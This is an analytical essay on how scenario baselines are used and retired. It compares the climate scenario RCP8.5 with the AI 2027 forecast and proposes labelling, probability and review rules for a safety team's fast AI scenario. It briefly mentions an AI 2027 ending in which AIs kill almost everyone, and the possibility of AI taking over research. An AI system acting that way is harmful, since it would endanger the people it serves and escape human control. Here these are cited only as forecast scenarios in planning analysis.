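Van Vuuren and colleagues tried to prevent the old mistake by stating that the high scenario is neither business as usual nor a no-policy reference, and that the medium one isn't a "most likely" scenario. They also decline to give probabilities, because calculating them would take subjective choices that researchers don't agree on. They ask only that each scenario be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is "non-negligible". Planners therefore have seven scenarios and no central case. Pielke suggests using the range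 between the medium scenario and the next one down, in which countries strengthen their policies late, as the central case. That range is about 2.3°C to 3.0°C. He expects some researchers to use the high scenario as a baseline despite the warning. He is probably right, because readers who want to know what will happen without further policy will look for an answer even if no scenario is labelled as one.

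Extreme warming also remains possible even though the scenario was dropped. Hausfather estimates a one in four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150 under the medium scenario. WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* says that warming could pass 4°C by 2100. Planners who must protect against 4°C can therefore drop RCP8.5's assumptions about coal and still plan for that temperature.

### Was it ever plausible?

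Hausfather and Peters argue that RCP8.5 was always a worst case and became less plausible as clean energy grew cheaper. When it came out in 2011, global emissions had risen by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%, so continued rapid growth seemed realistic. Chris Smith, who helped design the new scenarios, told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 wasn't implausible in 2010 but that "we've now made it an implausible future".

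Pielke thinks RCP8.5 was flawed from the start, and disagrees that cheap renewables or climate policy made it implausible. His main evidence, discussed in AEI's *The battle for climate science and policy past and why it matters*, is a 2017 paper by Ritchie and Dowlatabadi. They argued that energy modellers had based their outlooks on estimates of all the coal in the ground, and that this systematic error had led scenarios to project a return to coal since the 1970s. If so, the designers of RCP8.5 had inherited a mistake about how much coal people would ever find worth mining.

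Estimates that don't depend on RCP8.5 can help separate the two explanations. Before governments signed the Paris Agreement in April 2016, the International Energy Agency expected about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, and the research group Climate Action Tracker expected about 3.6°C. Climate Action Tracker's estimate for current policies has since fallen to 2.6°C. Changes in method may account for some of the fall, but a full degree is hard to explain unless energy costs and policies also improved. But even then, neither organisation expected anything close to RCP8.5's warming. Hausfather and colleagues concede that a tripling of CO2 emissions by 2100 may never have been very plausible, though a doubling was possible.

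So Pielke seems right about the most extreme part of the scenario, and Hausfather and Peters seem right about the change in what a reasonable person should expect. Other planners need a different remedy for each problem. They should catch an input that is wrong from the beginning when someone first proposes the scenario as a baseline, and they need regular reviews to catch a scenario that has become outdated. RCP8.5 had neither safeguard outside a cycle of six or seven years.

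Pielke and Ritchie also disagree with RCP8.5's defenders about how much harm it did. *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie 2021) calls the continuing misuse of scenarios one of this century's most significant failures of scientific integrity. It compares the misuse to a case in breast cancer research, where erroneous studies stayed in the literature and kept misleading other scientists. The comparison fits studies that used RCP8.5 to predict what will probably happen by a certain date, but it fits poorly for studies of what 4°C of warming does, because those effects don't depend on how much coal people burn. Pielke's claim that governments and researchers have built on "a foundation of sand" doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of study.

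He isn't satisfied with the new high scenario either. Its April version reached 6.7 watts per square metre in 2100, above the limit of about 6 that he and two colleagues had set for the plausible range. He also calls its population assumptions ridiculous. More generally, he complains that scenario designers have no systematic way of checking plausibility. That complaint is hard to answer while they define "plausible" without a number.

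### The executive order and Trump's post

The White House also took up the argument in May 2025, when it issued an executive order on scientific standards that listed federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. It called RCP8.5 a worst case with highly unlikely assumptions and noted that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. *Factcheck*, a Carbon Brief article by McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), reproduces the passage.

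Most critics of RCP8.5 would agree with both statements, but neither fits the complaint. According to the order, the agencies had used the scenario to assess the effects of climate change in a "higher" warming scenario, which is a reasonable use of a worst case. The White House took a warning against calling the scenario likely and applied it to agencies that had described it as high.

A year later, on 16 May 2026, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its own projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney and colleagues found several errors in his post. The IPCC doesn't create or own the scenarios, and it had admitted nothing. RCP8.5 was never a forecast, so a world that turns out differently doesn't prove it wrong. Van Vuuren estimates that the world is still heading for 2.5–3°C of warming. Several newspapers and websites nevertheless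 repeated the claim that the IPCC had made or changed the scenario.

Hausfather and colleagues found the post ironic, because the new high scenario assumes the kind of policy reversal that Trump's government supports. Mann had been right in 2020 that opponents of climate policy would use the criticism. But the long delay in retiring RCP8.5 may have made its retirement more useful to them. If scientists had spent fifteen years calling it an extreme case, they could have dropped it without much notice. Because so many had called it business as usual, dropping it looked like an admission of error.

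### How newspapers read AI 2027

AI 2027 had a different problem from RCP8.5. Its story was close to what its main author thought most likely when he wrote it, so he hadn't presented an extreme case as the expected one. Readers mistook the most likely year for a firm prediction, and when the forecast later changed, they saw the change as a retreat from that prediction.

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction that named articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc. and the Daily Mirror. The Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left", and Inc.'s headline was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". Kokotajlo had not predicted that. Even in the AI 2027 ending where the AIs kill almost everyone, they do it in 2030.

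Besides confusing modes with medians, some of the articles attributed a forecast to the wrong person. The Project's website showed by default a date based on Lifland's assumptions, and journalists reported it as Kokotajlo's despite a note on the page identifying it as Lifland's. The Project has since made Kokotajlo's assumptions the default and added a paragraph on uncertainty to the foreword of AI 2027.

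Kokotajlo and his co-authors stated their uncertainty several times in the text, but a journalist with one line for the forecast will use the year in the title. Scenario writers who want to avoid this can leave the year out of the title.

Toby Ord expects people who warned about fast AI to be discredited if 2027 passes quietly. How much discredit they would deserve depends on the probability they gave. Suppose the safety team gives a 20% weight to a forecaster who puts the chance of powerful AI during 2027 at 20%, and the rest to its own forecast, which puts that chance at 4%. If nothing happens, the forecaster's weight should become

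(0.2 × 0.80) / (0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.96) = 17%

The quiet year is very little evidence against the forecaster, who gave it an 80% chance. If the forecaster had instead given a 60% chance that the year would not be quiet, the weight on the forecaster's view would fall from 20% to 9%. The forecasts of November 2026, when Lifland and his colleagues said they expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, are closer to the second case. A quiet 2027 would therefore count against those forecasts much more than against AI 2027 as presented in 2025. Lifland and his colleagues assumed that nobody deliberately slows down, so a long pause during 2027 would leave their forecast untested.

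### Dropping a fast baseline too soon

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so retiring a high-end scenario as soon as events fell behind it would often have been a mistake, even though the history of RCP8.5 might seem to support doing so. In July 2022, Lifland wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. He then made his median date for human-level AI about ten years earlier.

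The survey from the end of 2024 shows a more mixed record. Epoch AI reports these median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
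| Will OpenAI raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats to "high"? | 30% chance | Yes |

Half of the people surveyed expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, but respondents still guessed too low on cybersecurity and computer use. Epoch AI thinks many of them also underestimated how much AI could help non-experts create biological threats. However, they were almost exactly right about mathematics and research engineering and too optimistic about software, so adding a fixed amount to every forecast would have made some less accurate. For a safety team, the misses on cybersecurity and biological threats matter most, because preparing too late does the most damage in those areas.

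Forecasts also change direction faster than an organisation can. The AI 2027 forecast moved later until January 2026 and earlier again in April. Suppose a company had stopped work on a two-year security upgrade in response to the January news, restarted it in April and then needed three months to bring the staff back. It would have saved a few months of salaries but would finish six months late. The safety team's forecast gives powerful AI a 10% chance of arriving within two years and an 18% chance within three, so the delay would raise the chance that it arrives before the upgrade is finished from 10% to about 14%.

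### Rules for keeping, changing or retiring a baseline

The safety team can write down four things before anyone outside it uses the fast case.

The scenario's title and every chart need a label stating its role, so that the label is still there when someone copies part of the report. "Fast case for testing safeguards, 10% likely" is clumsy but hard to misread. A reader of the AI Futures Project's correction recommended agreeing on fixed meanings for words such as "likely" and "possible", an idea known as words of estimative probability. Fixed meanings would also have helped with "plausible" in climate research.

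The team should publish its probability for the fast scenario next to its central case, so that anyone who quotes the first will also see the second. For example: "We think there is a 10% chance that AI will do almost all of our research before January 2029. We think this is slightly more likely than not to happen after 2034." The team should also say whether these probabilities account for a possible deliberate slowdown.

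The deadline has to be a date, because "within two years" moves forward every day and never expires. On the team's forecast, there is a 4% chance of powerful AI during 2027, 6% during 2028 and 8% during 2029. If 2027 passes quietly, the chance of arrival before January 2029 falls to 6%:

(10% − 4%) / (100% − 4%) = 6%

But the chance of arrival within the *next* two years, before January 2030, is now higher than the original 10%:

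(18% − 4%) / (100% − 4%) = 15%

A team that wrote only "two years" could cite the same quiet year as a reason to drop the fast case or to give it more staff. If it had written dates instead, it could remove the 2029 deadline and still decide to prepare for 2030.

Climate researchers replace their scenarios, which run from 2015 to 2100, every six or seven years, or about 8% of the period covered. The same share of a two-year scenario is about two months. A full review that often would take too much of a small team's time, but a short check every two months and a full review twice a year seem manageable. Between reviews, the team leaves the baseline alone unless one of the signs it has listed appears.

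**The evidence that would change it.** The plan already contains signs for moving people between projects. For the baseline itself, the team also has to estimate how much more likely each sign is if the fast case is true. It multiplies the odds of the fast case, which are 1 to 9 at a probability of 10%, by the ratio of the two likelihoods. With invented likelihoods, and leaving aside the effect of time passing, the results are:

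| Sign during 2027 | Chance of seeing it if the fast case is true | Chance otherwise | Probability of the fast case after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents finish most week-long research projects without help | 70% | 10% | 44% |
| AI's effect on the speed of research doesn't grow for a year | 5% | 30% | 2% |
| A well-known forecaster moves a date back by a year | 30% | 40% | 8% |

The last row shows why the news of January 2026 was a poor reason to abandon a fast scenario. Forecasters often revise their dates whether or not the fast scenario is true, so one revision is weak evidence either way. The team should write down its likelihoods before the year starts, because afterwards people can always find a reason to dismiss whichever signs, missing or present, count against the baseline decision they prefer.

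The team can then attach a decision to each level of probability. If the fast case rises above 50%, the team should call it the expected course, plan long projects around it too, and write a still faster scenario for testing safeguards. Lifland and his colleagues reached roughly this point in November 2026 with their forecast for 2027.

At the other end, the team can retire the case when it no longer justifies one full-time person. With the same leverage of 3 as in the earlier budget example, the fast case's share of the staff is

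3p / (1 + 2p)

where p is its probability. One person in twenty is 5%, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%. For a department of 200, one person is only 0.5% of the staff, and the threshold drops to about one in 600. Large organisations should therefore keep an unlikely baseline for longer than small ones, and governments longer still. In the table, a year without growth in AI's effect on research brings the fast case down to 2%, just above the small team's threshold.

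To avoid stopping work in January and restarting it in April, the team should retire the case only if the probability is below the threshold at two full reviews in a row. It can bring the case back after a single full review at or above the threshold. Waiting for the second review before retiring the case is sensible when restarting a security project costs more than running it for another six months.

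When the team retires the scenario, it should publish the reason and say what it is still preparing for. AI systems could still take over research by 2030 even if AI 2027's predictions of a secretive leading company and a stolen model turn out to be wrong, much as 4°C of warming remains possible without the coal use that RCP8.5 assumes. The team should also keep the old version available, with its dates and probability unchanged, so that later forecasters can check which of its predictions were wrong.
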